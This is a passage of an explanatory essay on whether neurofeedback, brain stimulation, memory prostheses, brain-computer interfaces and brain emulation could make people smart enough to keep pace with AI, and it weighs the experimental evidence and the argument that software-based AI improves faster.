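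A fair test would give one group hundreds of hours of varied, personalised training and another group an equally demanding course that seemed just as promising. Months later, both groups would take many kinds of tests that neither had practised, then learn a new subject. If g had risen, the trained group would do better on nearly all the tests, with the largest gains on those with the highest g loadings. It should also learn the new subject faster.

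The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, it would need about 16/d² people in each group, or 400 for a difference of 3 IQ points (0.2 standard deviations). Testing people both before and after the training would reduce this number. With 35 people in each group, as in Jaeggi's experiment, a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

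If the trained group became much better at everything it had practised but did no better than the control group on the unfamiliar tests and learned the new subject no faster, that would be strong evidence against the reply. A gain of 3 points would show that some far transfer is possible, but it would not come close to giving an average person the abilities of the highest scorers.

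## Reading and changing brain activity directly

Every kind of training described so far reaches the brain through the senses. Scanners and electrodes let a computer respond directly to brain activity. Machine learning makes this practical because it can find patterns in the recordings that nobody could spot by eye.

These systems work in a loop. A device records brain activity, and a trained program called a decoder uses it to estimate what the brain is doing, such as whether the person is likely to remember the word on the screen. The computer then chooses an intervention, perhaps a pulse of current or feedback on how the person is doing, and measures the result. Some systems use that result to update their model before the next round. The loop changes activity only briefly. Any lasting effect depends on the brain's plasticity, because no device can directly set the strengths of a person's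 synapses.

### Training a pattern of activity

Neurofeedback shows people a measure of their own brain activity so they can learn to change it. In earlier versions, people learned to raise or lower the activity of a whole brain region. With a decoder, researchers can train people to produce a particular pattern of activity within a region.

*Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) used this method to improve people's perception of something they weren't looking at. Ten volunteers first viewed striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees while functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, recorded two early visual areas of the cortex. The researchers trained a decoder to predict from the recordings which angle a person was seeing. For each angle, the decoder multiplies the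 activity at each point by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the three totals into probabilities.

The researchers then picked one angle at random for each person. For five or ten days, the volunteers tried to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc's size depended on the decoder's probability for the chosen angle, and larger discs earned more money. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, with one number as the reward for each attempt. None of the volunteers worked out what the disc measured, and when later asked to pick the angle they had trained on, they did no better than chance.

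The volunteers saw no stripes during this training. Afterwards, they were better at identifying the trained angle in noisy pictures, but no better at identifying the other two. Those who had produced the pattern more over the whole training tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.87).

The untrained angles are a good control, because enthusiasm or general practice should have helped with all three. Six other people who took only the tests didn't improve. The volunteers also couldn't have succeeded just by exciting the whole area, because the decoder's weights were about equally divided between positive and negative. If two points have weights of 1 and −1, raising the activity of both by the same amount leaves the total unchanged. But ten people is a small sample, and the improvement was significant at only one of the four noise levels.

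Those volunteers got better at seeing something they could already see. Iordan and colleagues tried to create a distinction that people hadn't made before in *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024). AZoLifeSciences' *Molding the Mind* (2024) describes the method. The researchers designed abstract shapes that varied in two ways, recorded how each person's brain responded to them, and divided the shapes into two categories along a randomly chosen boundary. During training, a shape wobbled on the screen, and people tried to find a mental state that would steady it. The wobbling decreased when activity in their higher visual areas moved closer to the pattern for the shape's assigned category.

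After five or six days of this, people distinguished shapes on either side of the trained boundary more sharply than shapes on either side of an untrained one, although nobody had told them there were categories. People whose brain activity changed more also tended to have larger changes in perception. In the University of Rochester's *Sculpting the brain (without chisel or scalpel)*, Iordan describes this as giving the brain a category that ordinary learning would also have produced.

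That result is remarkable, but the method was a slow way to teach a category. In the L-WISE experiments, people got better at telling four moth species apart after about 15 minutes of ordinary pictures and feedback. Iordan's method is valuable mainly because it tests whether a change in brain activity causes a change in perception.

A related experiment had a less certain result. Peng, Wammes and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback*, showed 20 healthy adults a piece of furniture, such as a bed, and rewarded them for activating their brain's pattern for another, such as a chair. Over three training sessions, people got better at activating both patterns together. They then found it harder to classify images that blended the two objects. Their performance on an untrained pair didn't change significantly, but the difference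 between the trained and untrained pairs wasn't significant either (p = 0.24), so the behavioural effect may not have come from the feedback. The evidence from brain scans was somewhat stronger. Patterns for the trained objects became harder to tell apart in the hippocampus, and this change differed significantly from that for the untrained pair.

### Stimulating the brain when memory is failing

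In neurofeedback, people have to find the right brain activity themselves. Electrical stimulation changes activity directly, but its effect depends on what the brain is doing at the time. Stimulating the hippocampus and nearby areas without regard to timing has sometimes improved memory and sometimes disrupted it.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, used a decoder to choose when to stimulate the temporal cortex. They worked with 25 people with epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. The patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic, and then recalled as many of the words as they could.

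For at least three sessions, the researchers only recorded brain activity. They trained a separate decoder for each patient to predict from the electrical activity during each word whether the patient would later recall it. In later sessions, the computer made this prediction while the patient studied. If the predicted probability of recall was below 50 percent, it stimulated the brain for half a second. On some lists, it made the predictions but never stimulated, so the researchers had a matched set of words for comparison.

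The decoders were not very accurate. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that the patient forgot, a decoder would have ranked them correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15 percent more likely to recall the stimulated words, so a word with a 26 percent chance of recall would rise to about 30 percent. Stimulating other areas produced a slight decrease that was not statistically significant.

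This experiment had no group that received stimulation at random moments, so it didn't test whether the timing mattered. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with data from 50 patients. Recall improved by 12.4 percent in the 39 sessions with timed stimulation, but did not change significantly in the 22 with random timing. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2018 study, so this is not an independent replication.

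The benefit also varied with the location of the electrodes. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* reports that memory improved in 47 patients when the stimulation was near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant brain regions. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains when those fibres led to areas that people use to memorise words. Doctors place the electrodes to find seizures, so researchers can't yet choose the best location for each patient.

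### Letting an optimiser choose the settings

Stimulation through the scalp needs no surgery, so researchers can test it on healthy people. *Machine Learning in Cognitive Enhancement* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such studies have usually used fixed settings and had inconsistent results. A current that helps one person may do nothing for another, partly because heads differ in shape and size.

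Trying every setting on every person would take too long. Bayesian optimisation is a way to find a good one in few trials. The program keeps an estimate of how well each setting will work and how uncertain that estimate is. One common rule is to try the setting with the highest value of:

expected benefit + k × uncertainty

Here k controls how strongly the program favors currents whose effects are uncertain. Suppose one current has an expected benefit of 2 points with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has an expected benefit of 1 point with an uncertainty of 2. With k = 1, the program tries the second current, because its total is 3 instead of 2.5. If the person does badly, the program lowers its estimates for that current and similar ones, then chooses again.

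In *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust stimulation for people working at home, based on each person's initial ability and head anatomy. The personalised stimulation improved sustained attention in a double-blind trial with a sham condition, in which people wore the equipment without receiving the real treatment. It helped people who have trouble paying attention, according to Dolan (2025) in *AI-powered brain stimulation system can boost focus for those who struggle*. The University of Surrey's *AI-Powered brain stimulation at home could enhance concentration, new research finds* says that a company, Cognitive Neurotechnology, helped develop the patented system, so a trial by researchers with no stake in it would be useful.

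This loop is simpler than the one in the memory experiments because the program learns from a person's performance and never decodes their brain activity. Better attention might help someone study for longer, but the trial did not test learning.

### Memory prostheses

The timed pulses in the memory experiments contained no information about the words. A memory prosthesis is designed to supply a pattern that the hippocampus would produce if it were working well.

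Part of the hippocampus called CA3 sends signals to another part, CA1, as a memory forms. Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California record individual neurons in both areas while a patient does a memory task, then fit a mathematical model that predicts the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. During a later test, the model predicts CA1's firing in real time, and electrodes stimulate CA1 in that pattern. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports that the model accurately predicted CA1's firing in eight patients with epilepsy.

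Robert Hampson and colleagues published the first human test in 2018. The patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports an improvement in memory of 35 to 37 percent over baseline. As a control, the researchers also delivered random patterns of pulses, which left memory the same or made it worse, so the improvement depended on the pattern.

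Hampson's model reinforced whatever the patient was trying to remember, without distinguishing between memories. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to find patterns for particular content. They recorded from 14 patients looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and computed a fixed pattern of pulses for each patient and category. They removed anything the categories had in common, so an "animal" pattern should have been specific to animals.

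The patients then saw new pictures. Some came with the pattern for the right category, some with the pattern for a wrong one, and some with no stimulation. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar each picture looked. The researchers compared results with and without stimulation for each patient and category, which gave 67 comparisons:

| Stimulation | Memory significantly better | Significantly worse | No significant change |
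|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for the right category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Pattern for a wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

The right pattern helped only slightly more often than the wrong one, so the researchers concluded that the patterns were less specific than they had intended. The right pattern looked more useful among the six patients who had impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain. These patients accounted for all nine of the improvements with the right pattern and only two of the declines, while wrong patterns helped and harmed them equally often.

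These results are hard to trust in detail, because each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the right pattern. Roeder and colleagues estimate that each comparison had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect, but researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With so little data, some of the significant changes in both directions are probably due to chance. Another review, *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), calls work on memory devices "still largely exploratory".

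### What implants can read and write

Brain–computer interfaces for paralysed people are further along. They usually record from the part of the cortex that controls movement while the user tries to move or speak, and a decoder turns the activity into text or cursor movements. University teams have reported these results, each from one user:

| Team and year | Electrodes | What the user attempted | Output |
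|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2021 | 192 | Handwriting | 90 characters (about 18 words) a minute |
| Stanford, 2023 | 256 | Speech | 62 words a minute, 24 percent of them wrong |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 253 | Speech | 78 words a minute, 25 percent of them wrong |
| Davis, 2024 | 256 | Speech | About 32 words a minute, under 3 percent of them wrong |

People usually talk at around 150 words a minute. For someone who can't speak, even 32 words a minute is life-changing, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it. A typist at 120 words a minute produces an estimated 10 bits a second, so 78 words a minute is at most 6.5 bits a second. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, whose implant has 1,024 electrodes, reported in 2024 that its first user reached 8 bits a second on a cursor test. In January 2026 the company said 21 people were taking part in its trials.

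Adding electrodes may make decoding more accurate, but it can't make people decide faster what to say. These devices also depend on the user already knowing how to speak, because the decoder learns what brain activity accompanies an attempt to say a word.

Changing brain activity is harder than reading it. The most successful device is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. It has at most about two dozen electrodes and stimulates the nerve from the ear, leaving the brain to interpret the signals. Many users need months to understand speech well. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's cortex when his robotic hand touched an object. This roughly halved the time he took to pick up and move objects.

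In a study published in 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated points on the visual cortex one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind volunteers could recognise the shapes, one of them at up to 86 a minute. If every shape had been a letter, that would be about 17 words a minute, compared with 250 or more for ordinary reading. No implant yet delivers the meaning of a sentence, let alone a skill.

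### Restoring ability and improving it

Nearly all the evidence from implants comes from people who have lost an ability or have a neurological illness. Surgeons don't put implants in healthy people for memory experiments, because the risks of bleeding and infection would outweigh any benefit shown so far. The evidence for improving healthy people with implants therefore has to come from patients, whose results are discouraging.

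In Zhang and colleagues' study, timed stimulation improved recall by 21.5 percent among patients who normally remembered fewer than 30 percent of the words. Among those who remembered more, the gain was 2.8 percent and could easily have been chance. Part of this difference might be a statistical artefact, because someone who happens to do badly on the unstimulated lists will seem both to have a poor memory and to improve with stimulation. But the same artefact should have appeared in the group stimulated at random times, and the researchers found no relationship between usual recall and improvement in that group. The memory prosthesis that used patterns for each category also produced its improvements in people with impaired memory.

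Stimulation of this kind might help people with poor memories most. The computer intervenes when a person's brain enters a bad state for learning, and tries to shift it to a better one. Even if this works perfectly, the person will learn only as well as they do on their best days, so someone who rarely has lapses has little to gain.

Neurofeedback changed healthy people in these experiments, which suggests that ordinary adult brains can learn this way. But they learned very little. They got better at seeing stripes at one angle, or at telling apart two sets of abstract shapes. Nobody has used neurofeedback to teach a healthy adult something as complicated as a chess opening, and none of the experiments with decoders tested whether the training raised general ability.

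### Whether anyone needs the brain's "data format"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, support efforts to make people more intelligent but doubt that brain–computer interfaces are close to doing so. In an online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they point out that a technology for sending information from the internet into the brain already exists: the screen. The visual system takes in written words very well. An implant that merely delivered data would have to beat reading, and one that delivered a skill would have to fit it into the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and abilities. Researchers would need to know the "data format" the brain uses for such things, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they are far from working it out. (They also argue that AI will improve faster than augmented humans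 can, which is a separate question.)

Existing implants send information into the brain far more slowly than people can read it from a screen. A faster implant might not help, because the eyes already deliver much more information than anyone can absorb.

The data format is more complicated, because the experiments show that researchers can sometimes change brain activity without fully understanding its format. Shibata and colleagues couldn't explain how the visual cortex represents a tilted stripe, but they only had to show people stripes, record the activity and train a decoder. Iordan and colleagues used each person's own responses to create a category that the person had never learned.

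But both teams needed recordings of a brain already responding to the thing in question. A person who has never learned quantum mechanics has no activity pattern for solving a problem in it, so there is nothing to record and strengthen. Iordan's category was new, but it only divided a set of shapes the person could already see. A new skill requires many representations the person doesn't have yet, as well as the procedures for using them.

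One possible way around this is to record an expert's brain activity and translate the patterns for the pupil. In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues scanned people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used the scans to line up their patterns of activity in a visual area. A decoder trained on other people's aligned data could then identify what someone was looking at about as well as one trained on that person's own data. So different people's brains partly share a format, at least for vision. But the alignment works because everyone has responded to the same scenes, and a pupil who lacks a skill has no matching responses to align with the expert's. The method also can't translate from a superintelligence, because it has no brain to scan.

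Roeder and colleagues' study comes closest to directly testing the objection, because they tried to write specific content into memory. They used each patient's own recordings, distinguished only five broad categories, and showed the picture at the same time. Even so, the pattern for "building" could change a patient's memory of a plant. Better recordings might fix this problem, but for now the result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that loading knowledge is a long way off.

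### A co-processor that learns with the brain

Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has proposed a design called a brain co-processor that could work without decoding the format. It is an artificial neural network that receives recordings from the brain and sends back patterns of stimulation. Engineers specify the result they want, such as a hand closing around a cup, and train the network to produce stimulation that reduces the error, without specifying what any pattern means.

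Training the co-processor with backpropagation is difficult because the error appears in the person's behaviour, and the brain lies between the stimulation and that behaviour. Correcting the co-processor requires working out how a change in stimulation would change the behaviour, which depends on brain connections the computer can't read. Rao's solution is to train another network, the emulator, to predict how the brain will respond. The computer then sends the error backwards through the emulator as if it were the brain.

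The two-weight network from the discussion of backpropagation illustrates this. Suppose the co-processor's weight is w1 = 0.5 and the brain's is w2 = 2. An input of 1 then produces an output of 1, but the target is 2. The correct adjustment to w1 is +0.2, but calculating it requires w2, which the co-processor can't observe. So it sends test pulses and estimates that the brain multiplies them by 1.8. It therefore raises w1 by 0.18, to 0.68, and the output rises to 1.36. The estimate was wrong, but the correction still went in the right direction and was nearly the right size.

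The brain can learn too. If its own plasticity raises w2, the brain and the co-processor both move the output closer to the target, though the emulator then has to keep up with a changing brain. Because each adapts to the other, this approach combines two strategies that designers have usually pursued separately. Most devices leave the brain to work out how to handle their signals, Roeder explains in Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, whereas the Wake Forest team tries to match what the brain is already doing.

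An experiment with monkeys suggests that such a device could make lasting changes to the brain as well as assist it. In 2006, Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz used an implant that detected when a neuron at one site in the motor cortex fired and then stimulated a second site. After a day or two, the first site's output had come to resemble the second's, and the change lasted for more than a week after the researchers stopped the stimulation.

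Rao's idea is a good reply to the claim that engineers must understand the brain's format before they can use it, but a weaker one to the claim that they can't yet load a skill. Rao's group has tested the full design, with a co-processor and an emulator, in a simulation of a damaged brain controlling a hand, where it recovered most of the lost function. The hand's movements give the computer a clear error many times a minute. For mathematical insight, the error might be a failed proof after three hours of work, which gives the computer very little information about how to change each pulse. The emulator would also have to predict how stimulation affects reasoning across much of the brain, and today's implants record from perhaps a thousand places among some 100 billion neurons.

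Even a successful co-processor might not make a person more intelligent in the sense the LessWrong commenter intends. In the example, the co-processor can do all the learning, so that the output reaches its target but w2 doesn't change. The person would then have the ability only while the device was on. To find out how much the brain itself had learned, researchers would have to switch the device off and test the person again, as they test students without the chatbot.

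## Copying, enlarging and emulating minds

Better training methods account for only part of AI's progress. Engineers can also enlarge a neural network, and because it is stored as a file, they can copy, save and delete it. Lessons, AI tutors and implants have to work on a brain that nobody can copy or restore to an earlier state.

### What engineers can do with a file

| Step | What it contributes to AI | Nearest human substitute |
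|---|---|---|
| Adding parameters | Larger networks reach a lower loss on the same data | Larger populations, with more people working on a problem |
| Copying a trained model | Developers pay for the training once and can run the result millions of times | Schools, which have to teach every pupil from the beginning |
| Running copies in parallel and pooling what they learn | A model gets years of practice in days | Writing and conversation |
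| Returning to a saved version | A bad change costs only the computing time since the last save | Trying a change on a few volunteers and stopping early |
| Trying thousands of training recipes | Developers can keep what works without knowing why it works | Clinical trials and experiments in schools |

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and Patel estimates that the largest current models have more than 3,000 times as many. Nobody can enlarge an adult's brain. A larger population will include more exceptional people, who can divide a problem between them, but they have to tell each other what they have found. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. At that rate, dictating a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take 104 years, while a fast network connection can copy it in about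 13 seconds.

Pooling works because the copies are identical. Suppose two copies of a network each have a weight of 0.5 and train on different examples. One calculates a gradient of −2 for that weight and the other a gradient of −1. Engineers average these to −1.5 and, with a step size of 0.1, raise the weight to 0.65 in both copies. Each copy has now learned from both examples, and the two are still identical, so the process can repeat. Two students who read different books can only describe them to each other, because their synapses don't correspond and so can't be averaged.

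Returning to an earlier state is just as hard for people. An engineer whose network has developed a fault can load a version saved before the fault appeared, but Shiffrin and Schneider's letter-spotting experiment showed that people can't simply drop a habit once it has become automatic.

### Testing 100 recipes

The difference matters most when someone wants to find out which training works. Suppose a researcher wants to test 100 courses. Fine-tuning a model on the s1 problems took 26 minutes on 16 chips, so 100 courses of that length would take about 43 hours one after another, or 26 minutes if run at once on 1,600 chips. Every run can start from the same saved model, so differences in the results come from the courses, apart from some random variation in training.

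Children differ before the course begins, so the researcher has to compare large groups. Detecting a gain of 3 IQ points takes about 400 children per group if there is only one course to test. With 100 courses and the usual 5 percent threshold, about five useless ones would differ from the control group by chance. To keep the chance of even one such error near 5 percent, the researcher has to use a threshold of 0.05 percent for each course, and each group then needs:

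n = 2 × (3.48 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 930 children

Here 3.48 is the cut-off for the stricter threshold, 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and 0.2 is the gain in standard deviations. Including a control group, the total is about 94,000 children.

| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 100 copies | About 94,000 |
| One round of 100 courses | 26 minutes | One year |
| Ten rounds, each improving on the last | 4.3 hours | Ten years |

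Testing a method of raising children over a whole childhood is closer to pretraining a model, which took 28 days in *Index SLM Technical Report*. Ten tests, run one after another, would take about nine months for models of that size and 180 years for children.

This comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' advantage, because nobody can afford 100 full-size training runs of the largest models. Developers test recipes on small models and extrapolate to large ones, as DeepMind's researchers did for the Chinchilla scaling law. The closest equivalent in teaching children is to test a short lesson, but the trial with pathology residents showed how uncertain the benefits of one can be weeks later. A child also loses a year to a bad course, while developers can delete a model that a bad recipe has ruined.

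### The physical limits of a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the volume of a typical human brain at 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres and its weight at 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day, around a fifth of what a resting body uses. A single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts. The brain is very energy-efficient, but it depends on blood for both energy and cooling, whereas a developer who wants more computation can buy more chips and electricity.

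Nerve signals are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, and many fibres in the cortex carry them at 10 or less, while signals in a cable travel at about 200 million metres a second. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 17 milliseconds to travel the length of the brain. Doubling the brain's volume would make it 26 percent longer in every direction and increase these delays by the same percentage, unless the fibres also became thicker, which would take up some of the new space.

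More neurons wouldn't necessarily help. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion, three times as many as people, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

The longest delay is the roughly 20 years a child takes to become an adult. A better way of raising children discovered today would therefore produce its first adults in the mid-2040s.

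People may not be close to the best a human brain can do. Brains of similar size differ widely in ability, and better training may bring further gains. But AI developers can keep raising the limits of their systems, while teachers can't raise the limits of a student's brain.

### A brain as software

Many of these barriers would disappear if the learner were a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation has to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain, while a simulation only has to produce the right outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory if the writer did.

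To build a brain emulation, researchers would have to record how living neurons behave, map how the neurons connect, and fit a computer model to both. Mapping individual synapses destroys the brain, because researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices, and photograph each slice under a microscope. They then use AI to trace the neurons from one slice to the next.

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map so far by number of neurons, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain say that mapping a human brain is not yet possible.

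| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Map of the synapses | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 in the whole body | About ten complete maps | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Mostly particular circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent | Parts of the cortex |
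| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, under a millionth | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

The human model in the last row comes from Fudan University in China. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, running on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The researchers extrapolated its wiring from a scan of one of their own brains that was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. So computers can nearly handle the size of a human brain, but this model was not an emulation of anyone, and researchers mostly lack the data to make one.

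In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in a model of a fruit fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body and translated it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to move like a fly, carried out the instructions.

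The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the controllers produced most of the behavior in the video. A three-line script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. This objection is decisive against the video as evidence of an upload, though not against the project as engineering. Eon Systems concedes that its team set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that learning is largely missing.

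### An emulation that can't learn

The lack of learning is the biggest gap for anyone who hopes to train emulated people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, points out that most demonstrations hold synapse strengths fixed. A human emulation like that might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form memories, so training would have no effect on it.

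Researchers would like to watch the same synapses in a working brain for hours or days to find the rules by which synapses change. The methods that show a whole brain's synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only a single moment. The rules also seem delicate. Sedatives and lack of sleep both impair memory, which suggests that small chemical errors in an emulation could change how it learned without obviously breaking it. The essay proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring what changes. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many it would take.

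Forecasts have nevertheless become more optimistic. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that checking the map by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and $100 million, using methods that swell the tissue, label neurons in different colours and automate the checking. Schons considers a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar timeframe.

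### What software people could and couldn't do

If researchers solved all this, copying an emulation and restoring a saved version would be easy, but running it would be expensive. The 2026 essay estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like the H100, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and could run at up to about five times human speed. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The author calculated these figures with an AI model and describes them as rough.

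These figures give a rough cost for the 100 courses. A year of experience would take 73 days at the highest speed. One hundred copies would use two million chips, about 5 percent of the essay's forecast for the world's supply at the end of 2026, and cost about $7 billion. The researchers wouldn't need 94,000 pupils, because the copies would start out identical, but the researchers would learn only which course suited the one person who was copied.

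The LessWrong thread included the caveat that the training might take at least hundreds of subjective years. At five times human speed, 200 subjective years would take 40 calendar years and cost $14 billion at the same prices.

Pooling what two copies had learned would still be difficult. After a year apart, they would have grown and lost different synapses, so their connections would no longer match one to one. Averaging the connections continuously, as engineers do with artificial neural networks, might keep them matched, but nobody knows whether a mind with two streams of experience would make sense of either. Enlarging an emulation would also raise the question of where to connect the extra neurons.

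Developers might reduce the computing power that emulations need by distilling them into ordinary neural networks. These networks would have far more information to learn from if developers could train them on the activity of each brain region, rather than only on the emulation's behaviour. The essay's author thinks distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories would change over years.

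### Would it be the same person?

Suppose Anna agrees to a scan that destroys her brain, and researchers then train the resulting emulation until it is a brilliant mathematician. Has Anna become a brilliant mathematician? *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that calling an emulation an "upload" implies that it is in some sense the original. Some philosophers think a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, and on that view Anna has survived and improved. Others think a person is a living organism, in which case Anna died and the researchers taught someone else.

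Copying makes the first view harder to hold. If the researchers run two emulations and train only one, both have an equal claim to be Anna, but only one is a mathematician. If both were the same person as Anna, they would also have to be the same person as each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity matters less than people think. On his view, Anna could have most of what she wants from survival even if neither copy is strictly her.

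If the scan left Anna unharmed, she would be no better at mathematics afterwards, however much her copy learned. It would be strange if the same training counted as enhancing Anna just because the scan had destroyed her brain. An improved copy is therefore better described as a new, more capable person who remembers being her.

The copy might still help living people if researchers used it to find good lessons. It would be the detailed model of a particular brain that, according to the LessWrong thread, the training might need. But if the scan destroyed the brain, the person the lessons were designed for could not take them. A less exact model of a living brain might be more useful. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though its usefulness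 and feasibility are in doubt.

### Could enhanced people keep pace with AI?

In an October post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can haz futureburger?*, bhrdwj (2025) suggested that people might keep up with superintelligence by learning how to learn. The post listed early reading, memory techniques, meditation, shorthand and AI teachers, and proposed that distillation would work for humans as it does for models. Michael Dickens replied that even a brain that learned perfectly would have physical limits, while an AI could add more transistors.

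In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that any discovery that made people much more intelligent would probably help machines sooner. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle match a racing car, but engineers who can build that horse could have built the car long before. Similarly, if neuroscientists began to work out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-finished theory before anyone had turned it into a treatment.

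The five steps that depend on software make this argument stronger than the analogy alone. Researchers can build a general insight about learning into a model and test 100 variations within days, while the first trial on people is still recruiting. The argument is weaker for gains that fix specifically human problems, such as better sleep or better schools, which would not help a machine. But those gains end once the problem is fixed.

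Emulated people would escape some of the biological limits, but they would probably arrive too late to compete with AI. The 2026 essay forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even with such an AI's help, emulating a human would take at least about another year. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

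But losing the race wouldn't make enhancement useless. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo even though the programs remained far stronger, and Lichtman and Tao got new theorems from a machine's proof because they could understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that "humanity should be augmenting humans", because smarter people might find a way out of the danger they expect from AI. Somewhat smarter people could check more of an AI's work, but if the AI were far enough ahead, they might be no better at judging it than anyone else.

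The order of arrival is also partly a political choice. If governments halted the development of more powerful AI, enhanced people wouldn't have to outrun it. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt and don't consider enhancement a substitute for it. The 2026 essay agrees that emulation would matter mainly during a worldwide moratorium, but it puts the chance that there will be one and that emulations will be useful during it at about 1 percent, which is little more than a guess.

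A halt would also have to last as long as the enhancement takes. Five years would allow a few rounds of year-long courses for adults, but would end before a child raised by a new method had started secondary school.
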